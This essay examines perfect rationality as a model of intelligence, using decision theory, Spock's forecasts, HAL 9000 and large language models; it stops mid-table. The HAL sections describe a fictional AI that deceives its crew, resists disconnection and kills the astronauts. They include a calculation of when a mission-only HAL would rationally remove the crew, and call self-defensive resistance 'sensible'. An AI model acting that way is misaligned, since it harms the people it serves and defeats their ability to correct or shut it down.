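# Is perfect rationality a coherent model of intelligence? Spock, HAL 9000, human minds and real AI systems

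## What is a perfectly rational mind supposed to be?

Perfect rationality is an idealised standard for thinking and choosing. In decision theory, the field that studies choice under uncertainty, a perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility given its evidence, and its thinking uses no time or resources. An agent is anything that perceives and acts, such as a person, a firm or a program. Expected utility scores an action by how good its possible outcomes are and how likely each one is. Economists have used the standard to model buyers and sellers, and computer scientists have used it to define what an intelligent machine ought to do. The public knows a looser version, strongly influenced by two fictional characters of the 1960s, Spock and HAL 9000.

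Spock is the science officer of the starship *Enterprise* in the television series *Star Trek*, where Leonard Nimoy played him from 1966. His mother is human and his father is a Vulcan, a member of a species that lives by logic and suppresses its emotions. HAL 9000 is the computer that runs a spaceship in Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968). HAL speaks in a calm voice, beats an astronaut at chess and says the computers in its series are "foolproof and incapable of error". When two astronauts plan to disconnect it, HAL kills all but one of the crew.

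### Four claims in one picture

The popular picture of such a mind runs together four claims:

- it follows logic
- it makes no errors
- it has no emotions
- reason alone supplies its goals, so that any two perfectly rational minds with the same facts would want the same things.

The four claims are independent, although a character who fits all of them gives the audience no reason to separate them. A pocket calculator has no emotions and follows the rules of arithmetic, but it has no goals. A chess program has a goal, but its programmers chose it, and no amount of calculation about chess would have shown that winning is better than losing. Someone who reasons validly from a false premise follows logic and can still reach a false conclusion. An argument for one claim therefore does not support the others.

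### Believing well and choosing well

Philosophers divide rationality into two parts. Epistemic rationality means forming beliefs that fit the evidence and the rules of logic and probability. Instrumental rationality means choosing the actions that best serve one's goals, whatever those goals are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), a person displays it insofar as she "adopts suitable means to her ends".

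A person can choose sensible means to her goal while holding an irrational belief. The entry describes someone who wants a gin and tonic and reaches for a bottle that actually holds petrol. Because she believes it is gin, her plan to mix it with tonic fits her goal. Whether that belief is rational depends on her evidence. If the bottle came sealed from a shop with a gin label on it, she reasoned well and was unlucky. If it reeks of petrol, her belief is irrational, and her skill at choosing means to her goal only helps her act on it.

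The same entry gives a harsher case, about goals. A madman wants above all to start a nuclear war, and he knows that pressing a certain button will start one. If he intends to press it, his intention fits his desire and his belief. On a desire-based theory of reasons, which holds that what a person ought to do depends on what he most wants, he ought to press the button. This is not so on a value-based theory, which ties the ends worth pursuing to what is valuable independently of anyone's desires. The idea that goals can be judged by reason is thus a serious position in philosophy, but it is not part of the formal ideal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes the subject as "a minimal account of rationality", one that leaves aside which values and preferences are appropriate. Decision theory takes the agent's goals as given and assesses whether the agent's beliefs,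 preferences and choices fit together.

### A worked example

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* sets out in full a standard example, the decision whether to take an umbrella on a long walk. The walker would like to stay dry and to have her hands free.

She starts with a degree of belief, which philosophers call a credence. If she is 30% confident that it will rain, her credence in rain is 0.3. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, one core norm is that her credences in a set of rival possibilities must not be negative and must sum to 1, so her credence in no rain must be 0.7.

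Next she needs a number for how much she values each outcome, its utility. The entry on rational choice gives 10 to being dry with free hands, 5 to being dry but carrying an umbrella, and 0 to being wet. The expected utility of an action $A$ is the utility of each outcome $o$ multiplied by the probability of that outcome if she does $A$, summed over all the outcomes:

$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

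With a 30% chance of rain, the sums are short.

| | Rain (0.3) | No rain (0.7) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 5 | 5 | 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 5 = 5 |
| Leave it at home | 0 | 10 | 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 10 = 7 |

She should leave the umbrella at home. With these utilities, taking it is better only if the chance of rain is above 50%. In the encyclopedia's version the chance is 60%, so taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, compared with 4 for leaving it.

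Now suppose that she looks out of the window before she goes and sees dark clouds. A second norm, conditionalization, governs what she should do with the news: her new credence in rain should equal her old credence in rain *given* dark clouds. Bayes' theorem, a consequence of the definition of conditional probability, shows how to work it out. Say that dark clouds come before 80% of rainy walks and 20% of dry ones. Out of 100 walks at a 30% chance of rain, 30 are rainy, and 24 of those start under dark clouds; 70 are dry, and 14 of those do. That makes 38 walks with dark clouds, of which 24 end in rain:

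$$P(\text{rain} \mid \text{clouds}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7} = \frac{0.24}{0.38} \approx 0.63$$

Leaving the umbrella is now worth about 3.7 and taking it is worth 5, so she should take it. Her goals have not changed, but the evidence changed her credence, and that changed the best action.

### What the example does to the popular picture

The claim about error needs the most correction. On the first set of numbers, the walker leaves her umbrella at home and gets soaked on three such days in ten. She has made no mistake on those days, because nothing she knew favoured taking it. Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* makes the general point that perfect rationality does not require omniscience, because the agent works out the expectation from its own beliefs. A perfectly rational mind can hold a false belief, lose a bet or send a ship to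 the wrong port, provided that it made the best of its evidence. It cannot reason badly from that evidence. HAL's boast is different and much stronger, because HAL promises correct results.

The example also doesn't support the idea that reason supplies the goals. Suppose a second walker has the same credences and ranks the three outcomes in the same order, but finds an umbrella more of a nuisance. The encyclopedia gives suitable utilities: 8 for dry with free hands, 4 for dry with the umbrella and 2 for wet. At a 63% chance of rain, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 for him and leaving it has one of about 4.2, so he leaves it. The two walkers are perfectly rational and agree about the chance of rain, yet they make opposite choices. They differ only in how much they mind getting wet compared with carrying an umbrella, which neither probability theory nor the expected-utility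 formula can determine.

The formula contains no term for emotion. Contemporary decision theorists usually treat utility as a measure of preference, and the theory allows any preference, selfish or unselfish, whatever its source. Someone who would rather die than let his child die can maximise expected utility as well as any miser. So the definition neither requires feelings nor rules them out. Whether a mind that has to act in the world could manage without feelings depends on how minds work, which the mathematics does not describe.

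Logic still constrains a rational agent's beliefs, but it has a smaller role than Vulcans give it. Russell and Subramanian trace an early, purely logical definition of rationality in AI to John McCarthy, a founder of the field, in 1958: an agent should take any action that it believes is guaranteed to achieve one of its goals. This works well for proofs and puzzles. It is little help to the walker, who wants both to stay dry and to keep her hands free. Taking the umbrella guarantees the first goal and leaving it guarantees the second, so both actions satisfy the rule. Logic alone can't settle the choice, because she also has to weigh how much each goal matters to her and how likely it is to rain.

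### Where the ideal serves as a benchmark

In economics, the perfectly rational agent is the "rational actor" of the textbooks. Russell and Subramanian explain that economists adopted it as an abstract model for forecasting and designing markets because it lets them prove theorems about how markets behave in equilibrium, the state in which no participant gains by changing course. The model can serve as a descriptive theory of how people choose or a normative theory of how they should. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that expected utility theory predicts people's decisions badly in many real situations, and that this does not settle whether people ought to follow it. Evidence that shoppers or investors break the rules counts against the descriptive theory, but under the normative theory it may only be evidence of human error.

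AI researchers adopted the normative use. In 1983 the computer scientist Jon Doyle proposed defining the whole field as the computational study of rational behaviour. The best-known textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, classifies the possible aims of AI by whether they concern reasoning or behaviour, and by whether the standard is human or rational (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2023, *(Ir)rationality in AI*). In the sense that concerns behaviour, a rational agent acts to achieve the best outcome or, under uncertainty, the best expected outcome. Correct inference is one way to do this, but a car that brakes the instant its sensor detects a pedestrian may be doing exactly the right thing without inferring anything. This ideal leaves open what goes on inside the agent, whereas the Vulcan ideal is mostly about reasoning, with every conclusion drawn step by step from what came before.

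### The systems now in use

Most of the AI systems that the public talks to were developed differently. A large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. Developers first train it on an enormous quantity of text. At each point in the text, the network gives a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word, and an automatic procedure slightly adjusts the values to raise the probability of the one that actually came next. Developers then train the network on sample conversations and on ratings of its answers until it behaves as an assistant. The software usually draws each word at random according to the network's probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. A reasoning model is an LLM that developers have also trained to write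 out intermediate steps before it answers or acts. They commonly give it problems with checkable answers, such as problems in mathematics or programming, and strengthen the patterns of working that led to correct answers. Either kind of model can carry out tasks as an agent if it has access to tools such as a web browser.

Whatever consistency the finished model has in its beliefs and preferences comes from this training. Nobody gives it a utility function to consult or a rule that its credences must sum to 1. This matters when researchers test the model against the ideal. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi argue that LLMs look irrational because researchers judge them by measures that differ from their training goals, not because they pursue those goals incorrectly. That seems right for a model that has only learned to continue text, since a faithful continuation of human writing will include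 human mistakes. It is a weaker defence of a reasoning model, because its developers rewarded it for correct answers.

### Three meanings of "coherent"

The question of whether perfect rationality is a coherent model of intelligence combines at least three questions, which may have different answers.

1. **Is the idea free of contradiction?** The notion of a largest prime number sounds harmless until someone proves that there cannot be one. Perfect rationality would fail in a similar way if its own requirements, such as the consistency axioms that preferences must satisfy, turned out to conflict.
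2. **Could a physical system meet it?** A perpetual-motion machine is easy to describe, and physics forbids it. The corresponding worry here is about time: an agent has to compute its choice while the world carries on, and Russell and Subramanian conclude that perfectly rational agents do not exist outside trivial environments.
3. **Is it useful as a standard even if nothing meets it?** No surface is free of friction, yet engineers calculate with frictionless surfaces and correct the result afterwards.

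Russell and Subramanian argue that basing AI on an impossible ideal opened a wide gap between theory and practice and held the field back, because designers learned very little from it about which program to build for a real machine. Engineers can work with a frictionless surface, which is also an unreachable ideal, because they know roughly how far a real surface departs from it and can correct for the difference. It is much less clear whether anyone can do this for a mind with limited time and memory.

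## Are Spock and HAL rational?

In decision theory, a rational mind believes what its evidence supports and chooses the actions that best serve its goals. Spock's beliefs often don't fit his evidence, at least on screen. HAL is harder to judge because the film, the novel and the sequel give different reasons for the killings. In some of these accounts HAL reasons badly, while in others it reasons well from goals that nobody should have given it.

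### The frightened aliens

In one episode of *Star Trek*, Spock commands a shuttle that has crash-landed on a planet whose inhabitants may be hostile. He decides on a display of force, expecting the aliens to see that the crew has better weapons, realize they would lose a fight and keep away. Instead the display enrages them and they attack. Spock calls this a "most illogical reaction" and tells McCoy, the ship's doctor, that he is not responsible for their unpredictability. McCoy answers that they were "perfectly predictable" to anyone with feeling.

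The writers stage the scene as a defeat for logic. Julia Galef, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, drew the opposite lesson in a talk to a sceptics' conference, transcribed in the forum post *Communicating rationality to the public*. Spock ignores ample evidence about how other minds behave, having worked for years among people who take offence and act against their own interests. His forecast is therefore a failure of epistemic rationality, and because his plan depends on it, he also fails to achieve his goal. A better reasoner would have given anger a substantial probability before deciding whether to threaten anyone.

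Galef calls this kind of character a Straw Vulcan, a term she took from TV Tropes, a website that catalogues storytelling conventions. The name plays on "straw man", a weak version of an opponent's view that a debater sets up to knock down. Writers present a Straw Vulcan as the rational one but give him bad reasoning, so that passion and intuition can succeed where he fails. An exceptionally rational character ought to do better than his crewmates.

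Galef thinks Spock is wrong to expect everyone else to be rational, and also wrong to withhold judgment until he has all the facts. When the ship meets an unknown black mass in space, he tells Captain Kirk that he has no analysis "due to insufficient information". But waiting for information takes time and sometimes adds danger, and a rational agent weighs the delay and danger against what the information is likely to be worth. Spock also distrusts intuition. After Kirk beats him at three-dimensional chess, Spock calls the captain's approach illogical, even though it worked.

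Galef's last two rules describe Spock's belief that a rational person has no emotions and cares only about measurable things such as efficiency. In one scene, Kirk, whom Spock had believed dead, walks in alive. Spock breaks into a smile, but later attributes his reaction to "quite logical relief" that Starfleet had not lost a highly proficient captain. Galef replies that it makes no sense to value efficiency in itself, because efficiency is only useful for getting things that someone cares about, such as a living friend. She goes further than decision theory, which allows an agent to value efficiency for its own sake but does not support Spock's belief that rationality requires him to do so.

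### Counting Spock's predictions

Because a few scenes might be unrepresentative, Galef searched all the transcripts of *Star Trek* episodes and films that she could find for her book *The Scout Mindset*. She looked for Spock's uses of words such as "odds", "probability", "chance" and "definitely", listed every prediction he made and noted whether it came true. Jackson reports in *Expert says Spock is a 'caricature' of rationality* that the events Spock called impossible happened 83% of the time. In general, the surer he was that something would happen, the less likely it was to happen.

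Forecasters call a person well calibrated if the events to which he gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Someone who guessed at random would show no link between confidence and results. Spock tended to be wrong more often when he was more confident, so anyone who bet against him would have made money. He could have discovered this by keeping track of his predictions, but Galef complains that he dismisses each miss and blames the world for not behaving as it should.

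The word "impossible" is also a problem because, taken literally, it means a credence of 0, and conditionalization can never raise a credence from 0. If the walker with the umbrella had started with a credence of 0 in rain, the top line of Bayes' theorem would have been 0.8 × 0, and her credence would have stayed at 0 however black the sky became. Spock may only mean "very unlikely", but the events he calls impossible happen five times out of six, which is far too often for very unlikely events.

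### The case for Spock

*In Defence of Spock*, a tongue-in-cheek forum post, raises the serious objection that viewers see only the days the writers chose to film. When Spock correctly judges that something is likely or unlikely, the result is usually dull television, so the writers leave it out. The post likens this to Berkson's paradox, in which the way cases are selected creates a correlation that the full set of cases does not have.

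An invented example shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose that Spock calls 1,000 events impossible and ten of them happen anyway. If the writers film those ten and only two of the other 990, the audience sees him proved wrong ten times out of twelve, or 83% of the time, although his true error rate is 1%. The post also points out that the *Enterprise* keeps surviving unknown dangers, which would be surprising if its first officer were incompetent.

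Readers of the post raised two objections. One reader imagined a forecaster who correctly predicts 365 sunrises and wrongly predicts one asteroid impact. He would be right more than 99% of the time, but people would still have good reason to call him bad at forecasting. The predictions shown on screen should count for more because lives depend on them. Another reader observed that Kirk overrules Spock even when Spock claims to be almost certain. Kirk was there on the uneventful days too, and a captain who had seen 990 correct predictions would be unlikely to risk his ship on the next one being wrong. This second objection is harder to dismiss, although viewers know about Kirk's decisions only through the same selected episodes.

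The NESS's *Spock vs Holmes* (2021), an article on a sceptics' blog, blames Spock's failed predictions on careless writing. Having him announce terrible odds to several digits is an easy way to create tension, but it soon stops working because regular viewers learn that the odds mean nothing. The scenes would be more frightening if he were usually right. On this view, Galef's tally measures the habits of television writers and tells us little about Vulcan philosophy, which the NESS doesn't consider necessarily flawed. This is compatible with most of Galef's argument, since she also thinks the writers built a caricature. Scientific American's *The Cognitive Science of Star Trek* objects that rationalist readings misrepresent the moral conflicts that drama needs. This may well be a good defence of the programme, but it doesn't address the inaccuracy of Spock's forecasts.

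Spock's defenders have their strongest case on emotion. In the series he has emotions and keeps them under strict control, though he is the best-known example of a mind without them. Galef herself says that she had misremembered the series and that Vulcans train themselves to suppress their emotions. In one episode, the spores of an alien plant break down Spock's control. He falls in love, finds shapes in the clouds, and after he is cured tells Kirk that he had been happy for the first time in his life. One reader of the forum post recalled that in the later series *Star Trek: Voyager*, the Vulcan officer Tuvok makes clear that his people distinguish many highly specific emotions for which English has no words.

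### Three versions of HAL's story

Kubrick's 1968 film came out alongside a novel of the same name by his co-writer, Arthur C. Clarke. Clarke published a sequel, *2010: Odyssey Two*, in 1982, and a film of it followed in 1984. The versions differ on what HAL does and, more importantly, on why.

In the 1968 film, HAL runs the ship *Discovery One* on a voyage to Jupiter. Two astronauts, Dave Bowman and Frank Poole, are awake and three more are in hibernation. HAL reports a fault in the AE-35, a unit of the communications antenna, but the astronauts can find nothing wrong with it. They shut themselves in a pod, where they believe HAL cannot hear them, and discuss disconnecting it. HAL reads their lips. When Poole goes outside to work on the antenna, HAL kills him with another pod. While Bowman is out recovering him, HAL turns off the hibernating astronauts' life support. It then refuses to let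 Bowman back in, telling him that the mission is too important for him to jeopardise. Bowman forces his way in through an emergency airlock and removes HAL's modules while HAL tells him that it is afraid. A recorded message then reveals the true purpose of the voyage, which Mission Control had hidden from him. The film leaves open whether concern for the mission fully explains HAL's actions.

In the novel, the ship is bound for Saturn and the order to disconnect HAL comes from Earth. HAL interrupts the transmission by faking an antenna failure. After Poole's death, Bowman starts to wake the sleepers, and HAL kills them by letting out the ship's air. Bowman survives by reaching a chamber with its own oxygen. Clarke's narrator says directly that HAL knew the secret and had orders to keep it from the two men it worked with.

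In *2010*, HAL's creator, Dr Chandra, restarts it and works out what went wrong. A new danger then forces the humans to flee in a way that will destroy *Discovery* with HAL on board. In the book they tell HAL this from the start, while in the film they lie to it at first. In both versions HAL learns the truth and helps them escape.

### Two incompatible orders

Chandra's diagnosis is the best-known explanation of HAL's behavior. HAL was designed for "the accurate processing of information without distortion or concealment", but its orders required it to conceal the voyage's purpose from the crew. As long as Bowman and Poole were alive and asking questions, HAL could not satisfy both demands.

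| HAL's options | Conceals nothing from a living crew | Keeps the secret | Crew survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the astronauts | Yes | No | Yes |
| Go on deceiving them | No | Yes | Yes |
| Kill them | Yes, as nobody is left to deceive | Yes | No |

If HAL's goals are those in the first two columns and the third has no weight, killing the crew is the only option that achieves everything HAL wants. On this reading, HAL reasoned validly from terrible goals, and much of the blame belongs to the people who set them. In the sequel novel, the order for secrecy came through Heywood Floyd, an official, but the film adaptation clears him and blames the White House.

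But conflicting goals do not usually drive a rational agent to such extremes. The walker with the umbrella wanted to stay dry and have her hands free, and she gave up some of one for the other. Mind Matters (2026) predicts that a machine would similarly give one order priority, most likely Mission Control's, without developing anything like a conscience. In that case, HAL would have kept the secret and everyone would have lived. Chandra's explanation therefore also has to assume that HAL's builders made both demands absolute, so that HAL could not trade any amount of one for the other.

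Clarke's first novel describes the same conflict differently. HAL was aware only of "the conflict that was slowly destroying his integrity". It had begun to make mistakes, and it would have denied them "like a neurotic who could not observe his own symptoms". In this version, the strain of deceiving its companions makes HAL reason badly, rather than coolly find the one action that satisfies two rules.

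The choice of version also affects how to interpret the false alarm about the antenna, which is supposed to prove that HAL can make mistakes. If HAL invented the fault to cut the ship off from Earth, the report was a lie, which may be wicked but doesn't require HAL to have believed anything false.

### HAL's belief in its own perfection

Kubrick gave a different explanation, that HAL "had an acute emotional crisis because he could not accept evidence of his ...". The Take's *Why Does HAL Breakdown and Become Hostile to Humans in “2001”?* quotes this from his interview with the critic Joseph Gelmis. Gelmis writes in *The Film Director as Superstar* that the interview grew out of meetings in 1968 and letters that continued through 1969.

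The crisis was possible because Kubrick had conceived HAL as an emotional machine. In the same interview, quoted in Far Out's *Stanley Kubrick once explained the purpose of HAL*, he described a coming world of machines with "the same emotional potentialities" as human beings. He had given a reason to the *New York Times* in April 1968. Kloman's *In 2001, Will Love Be a Seven-letter Word?* reported that Kubrick believed that most advanced computer technologists expected machines more intelligent than people to have emotions, which might be "a useful short-cut to forming attitudes". HAL's calm voice is therefore misleading, because its director did not think of it as a mind of pure logic.

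On Kubrick's account HAL reasons badly, and Bayes' theorem shows where. Suppose that HAL's fault reports are right 999 times in 1,000, and that a workshop test misses a real fault once in 100. (Both figures are invented.) The astronauts test the AE-35 and find nothing. If HAL was wrong, a clean result was certain; if HAL was right, it had a 1% chance. The probability that HAL was wrong is now

$$P(\text{HAL wrong} \mid \text{clean test}) = \frac{0.001 \times 1}{0.001 \times 1 + 0.999 \times 0.01} \approx 0.09$$

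One test has raised the probability that HAL is wrong from 0.1% to 9%. A second clean test, if it is independent of the first, raises it to 91%. Even an extremely reliable machine should therefore need only two such results to conclude that it has probably made a mistake. But if HAL starts with a credence of 0 in its own error, no number of tests can change its mind, and it has to suppose that each of them went wrong. That fits HAL's claim to the astronauts that no computer of its kind has ever made an error. Spock makes the same mistake when he says "impossible", if he means it literally.

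### Self-defence and duty to the mission

HAL may have killed because the astronauts were about to switch it off, or because it put the mission before everything else. The philosopher of mind Dennett (2020) examined both motives by putting HAL on trial in *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, an essay from 1996.

Dennett starts from the legal idea of *mens rea*, a guilty mind. A murderer must have the relevant purpose or belief but need not be able to feel guilt, so Spock could be convicted. Dennett compares HAL with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in a game in 1996. Deep Blue has purposes and beliefs in a limited sense, but it cannot commit a crime on a chessboard or reflect on its own thinking. Dennett thinks moral responsibility requires beliefs about one's own beliefs and desires about one's own desires. HAL seems to have these, since it notices when it meets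 something new and tells Bowman that it cannot rid itself of certain suspicions about the mission.

HAL can therefore be a candidate for blame, and Dennett first considers whether insanity might excuse it. HAL's designers may have given it internal states that direct its attention and set its priorities as emotions do. Dennett thinks there are good reasons to include them, and cites the neurologist Antonio Damasio's work on brain-damaged patients who had trouble making decisions. A mind with such states could also have a breakdown, as Kubrick said HAL did. Brainwashing might also excuse HAL if its training had left it closed to new evidence and argument, but Dennett finds little sign of this beyond HAL's mistake.

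Duress is a different kind of excuse, because it applies to an agent who reasons well. Someone who kills in self-defence has an overwhelming reason to do it. In the novel, HAL believes that disconnection will throw it into "an unimaginable state of unconsciousness". If HAL wanted to go on existing and believed that disconnection would end its existence, it was sensible to resist.

HAL's belief was mistaken. Bowman removes the modules without smashing them. Dennett considers this assault, not murder, because it leaves HAL in a coma it could wake from, and Chandra later wakes it. Dennett suggests that HAL's trainers may never have explained that it could be revived. If so, its false belief was reasonable given its evidence, like that of the drinker with the sealed bottle.

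In the film, self-defence explains HAL's attack on Poole better than it explains the deaths of the three hibernating astronauts, who had threatened nobody. A simple drive to survive also doesn't fit HAL's behaviour in *2010*, where it accepts its own destruction once it knows the reason.

Duty to the mission fits more of the story, including HAL's words to Bowman at the airlock. Dennett argues that if HAL believed its disconnection would endanger the mission, it faced the same dilemma as a person who values a mission above everything. He adds that we can't be sure what grounds HAL had for the belief. The grounds matter a great deal, as another set of invented numbers shows. Let a sound HAL, alone on the ship, have a 90% chance of completing the mission, and a faulty HAL only 20%. The astronauts without HAL have 60%. If HAL's credence that it is faulty is $p$, its chance of success alone is

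$$0.9(1-p) + 0.2p = 0.9 - 0.7p$$

This is better than 60% only while $p$ is below about 0.43. At $p = 0$, a HAL that cares only about the mission will get rid of the crew. Now suppose that HAL takes a wrong report as proof of a fault and that two tests have come back clean. Its credence in being faulty is then 0.91 and its chance of success alone is about 26%, so it should let Bowman switch it off, even though it still cares only about the mission. Indifference to human life therefore makes the killings rational only if HAL is also fairly sure that it is working properly. HAL had bad goals, but it reasoned well from them if the evidence justified its confidence, and badly if it had only refused to look at the evidence.

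### Can an intelligent machine be incapable of error?

Dennett considers HAL's boast of being incapable of error the weakest point in Clarke's story. HAL stands for "Heuristically programmed ALgorithmic computer", and a heuristic is a shortcut that usually gives a good answer with little computation but is sometimes wrong. Dennett argues that a machine that relies on heuristics but cannot err is close to a contradiction.

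His argument starts from combinatorial explosion. If HAL has ten possible actions at each step and plans 20 steps ahead, there are $10^{20}$ possible plans. Checking them all at a billion plans a second would take more than 3,000 years. A computer ten times faster could look only one step further in the same time. Any machine that has to act during the flight must leave most of the possibilities unexamined, and the best plan may be among them, so the risk of error can be very small but not zero.

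Some shortcuts are safe. If a program can prove that every plan beginning with a certain step is worse than one it has already found, it can skip those plans without missing a better one. Such proofs are hard to find when the outcome depends on what a frightened astronaut will do next. Even if HAL searched every plan, it could still be wrong, because its conclusions, like the walker's about the rain, also depend on its information.

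Dennett notes that HAL's boast includes an escape clause, "by any practical definition of the words". On that reading, HAL claims only to be extremely reliable, which a heuristic machine could be. If HAL had understood its boast this way, it would have had no reason to treat a mistake as unthinkable.

Dennett supports his argument with a remark by Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science: "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent." Turing made the remark in a 1947 lecture, although Dennett dates it to 1946. Turing added that several theorems amount to almost exactly that. He most plausibly meant results of the 1930s about the limits of mechanical proof, including his own of 1936. They show that no mechanical procedure can correctly determine, for every statement of formal logic, whether it has a proof.

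The central idea is easier to see in a later version about computer programs. Some programs finish and others run for ever. If a checker could always correctly predict which a given program would do, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on its own code. This program would run for ever if the checker's output was "finishes", and finish if the output was "runs for ever". The checker would be wrong in either case, so no such checker can exist. Whether a program finishes can be expressed as a statement of logic, so no procedure can settle all statements of logic either.

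A machine that takes on every question of this kind must sometimes either fail to answer or answer wrongly. Human mathematicians guess, follow hunches and correct their mistakes later, and a machine required to be infallible could not work that way. The theorems don't imply that HAL must misdiagnose an antenna, because they concern procedures that must handle every possible case, and a particular antenna may be easy to check. Dennett's argument from heuristics is more relevant to HAL's everyday work.

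Turing also wrote that the theorems "say nothing about how much intelligence may be displayed" by a machine that does not claim to be infallible. Dennett thinks that this answered the physicist Roger Penrose four decades in advance. In 1989 Penrose used theorems of this type to argue that human mathematicians can do something no computer can. But the theorems limit machines that must never be wrong, and human mathematicians are sometimes wrong. The theorems set no upper limit on the intelligence of a machine that makes mistakes and can discover them.

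## Is there one correct standard of rationality?

Calling Spock or HAL irrational assumes a standard of rationality that needs defending. Decision theorists have shown that maximising expected utility follows from four rules about preference, and that breaking some of these rules can guarantee a loss of money. Philosophers still dispute several of the rules, and even those who accept all four can disagree about what the ideal agent would do. They also disagree about whether goals themselves can be rational or irrational.

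### Four rules for preferences

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published the best-known set of consistency axioms in the 1940s. Their axioms concern lotteries, where a lottery is any set of outcomes with a probability for each. Leaving the umbrella at home when it may rain is one example. In the table, $X \succeq Y$ means that the agent likes $X$ at least as much as $Y$, and $X \succ Y$ means that she strictly prefers $X$. The lottery $pX + (1-p)Z$ gives $X$ with probability $p$ and otherwise $Z$, where $p$ lies strictly between 0 and 1.

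| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | She can rank any two lotteries, if only as equally good | $X \succeq Y$ or $Y \succeq X$ |
| Transitivity | Her rankings carry over from one pair to the next | If $X \succeq Y$ and $Y \succeq Z$, then $X \succeq Z$ |
| Continuity | Nothing is so good or so bad that small chances of it stop being small | If $X \succ Y \succ Z$, then $pX + (1-p)Z \succ Y$ for some $p$, and $Y \succ qX + (1-q)Z$ for some $q$ |
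| Independence | Adding the same chance of a third thing to both sides leaves her preference alone | If $X \succ Y$, then $pX + (1-p)Z \succ pY + (1-p)Z$ |

According to the theorem, an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that she always ranks lotteries by their expected utility.

The first walker's utilities of 10, 5 and 0 come from the choices she would make. We set her best outcome at 10 and her worst at 0, an arbitrary scale like Celsius or Fahrenheit. We then offer her a choice between staying dry under an umbrella and a gamble between her best and worst outcomes, and vary the odds until she doesn't mind which she gets. If that happens at a 50% chance of the best outcome, the umbrella's utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. The second walker, who finds umbrellas more of a nuisance, would take the gamble at any chance of the best outcome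 above one in three.

A person who satisfies the axioms maximises expected utility even if she never calculates anything. But the theorem doesn't show that she ought to satisfy them. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that anyone who uses the theorem to defend expected utility still has to explain why the axioms are requirements of rationality.

### Money pumps

The usual explanation for why rational preferences must follow certain rules is that a clever trader can take money from people who break them. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) opens with a job candidate in 1955 who is choosing between a full professorship at $5,000 (A), an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). She will give up $500 for a higher rank, so she prefers A to B and B to C. But she won't give up $1,000, so she prefers C to A.

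Suppose she holds contract A and the dean charges $20 for each swap, the price in the original story. She pays to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A. She now has the contract she started with and $60 less, though she preferred each swap to keeping the contract she had. The dean can then start again.

Gustafsson concedes that this version fails against anyone who looks ahead. If the candidate knows about all three offers, she can reason back from the last one. Once she had B, she would pay to return to A, so accepting B means ending up with A and less money. She would rather have C, so she swaps once, to C, and stops.

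The dean can do better by changing the order. He first offers to go away for $1 and leave her with A. If she refuses, he will offer to swap A for B, and if she refuses that too, he will offer to swap A for C. She would accept the last offer because she prefers C to A. Knowing this, she would accept the offer before it, because she prefers B to C. Refusing to pay at the start therefore leads to B, and she would rather have A, even after paying $1. So she pays, although she would have kept A for nothing by turning down all three offers. She predicts her own choices correctly, so the problem probably lies in her preferences.

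Few deans behave like this, but that doesn't affect the argument. Gustafsson assumes that being rational is not a matter of luck, so preferences that would force someone into an irrational act in one possible situation are irrational in every situation. If that assumption is right, the case against preferences that go in circles is strong.

### Dutch books

A similar argument applies to beliefs. Suppose someone is 60% confident that it will rain today and 60% confident that it won't. She should think $0.60 a fair price for a bet that pays $1 if it rains, and for one that pays $1 if it doesn't. If she buys both, she spends $1.20 and collects $1, so she loses $0.20 whatever the weather. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. If she were only 40% confident of each, a bookmaker would instead buy both bets from her for $0.80 and collect $1, so she would again lose $0.20.

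The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces the idea to a passing remark by Frank Ramsey. In 1955 the mathematicians John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse, that nobody can make a Dutch book against prices that obey the rules of probability, given some limits on the kinds of bet. Without that result, the argument would be much weaker, because a person whose credences obeyed those rules might still face a sure loss.

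The threat of losing money is not a complete argument, though, because she can refuse to bet. Someone could also buy both bets from her at $0.60 each, and she would then make a guaranteed $0.20 despite her inconsistent beliefs. The philosopher Alan Hájek, who drew attention to this possibility, also showed how to repair the argument. If people accept bets that favor them as well as fair ones, a person with consistent beliefs would take the free $0.20 too, and only the inconsistent person is exposed to the guaranteed loss.

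Ramsey and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti treated the loss as a sign of inconsistency. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* (2020) illustrates this with someone who accepts each bet on its own but would not accept them bundled together for a guaranteed loss. The bets together are certain to pay $1, but her prices for them add up to $1.20.

The rational answer is less clear when someone has to give odds on a complicated logical statement and has no idea whether it is true. Putting it at 50% seems sensible, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this may reflect her evidence better than a guess of 0 or 1 would. But one common form of the rules of probability requires a credence of 1 in every truth of logic, so 50% breaks the rules, which fit a mind that already knows all of logic.

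### The Allais choices

The best-known case against independence comes from the French economist Maurice Allais. He offered two choices, one between the first two lotteries in this table and one between the last two.

| | 1% chance | 10% chance | 89% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Lottery 2 | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| Lottery 3 | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
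| Lottery 4 | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

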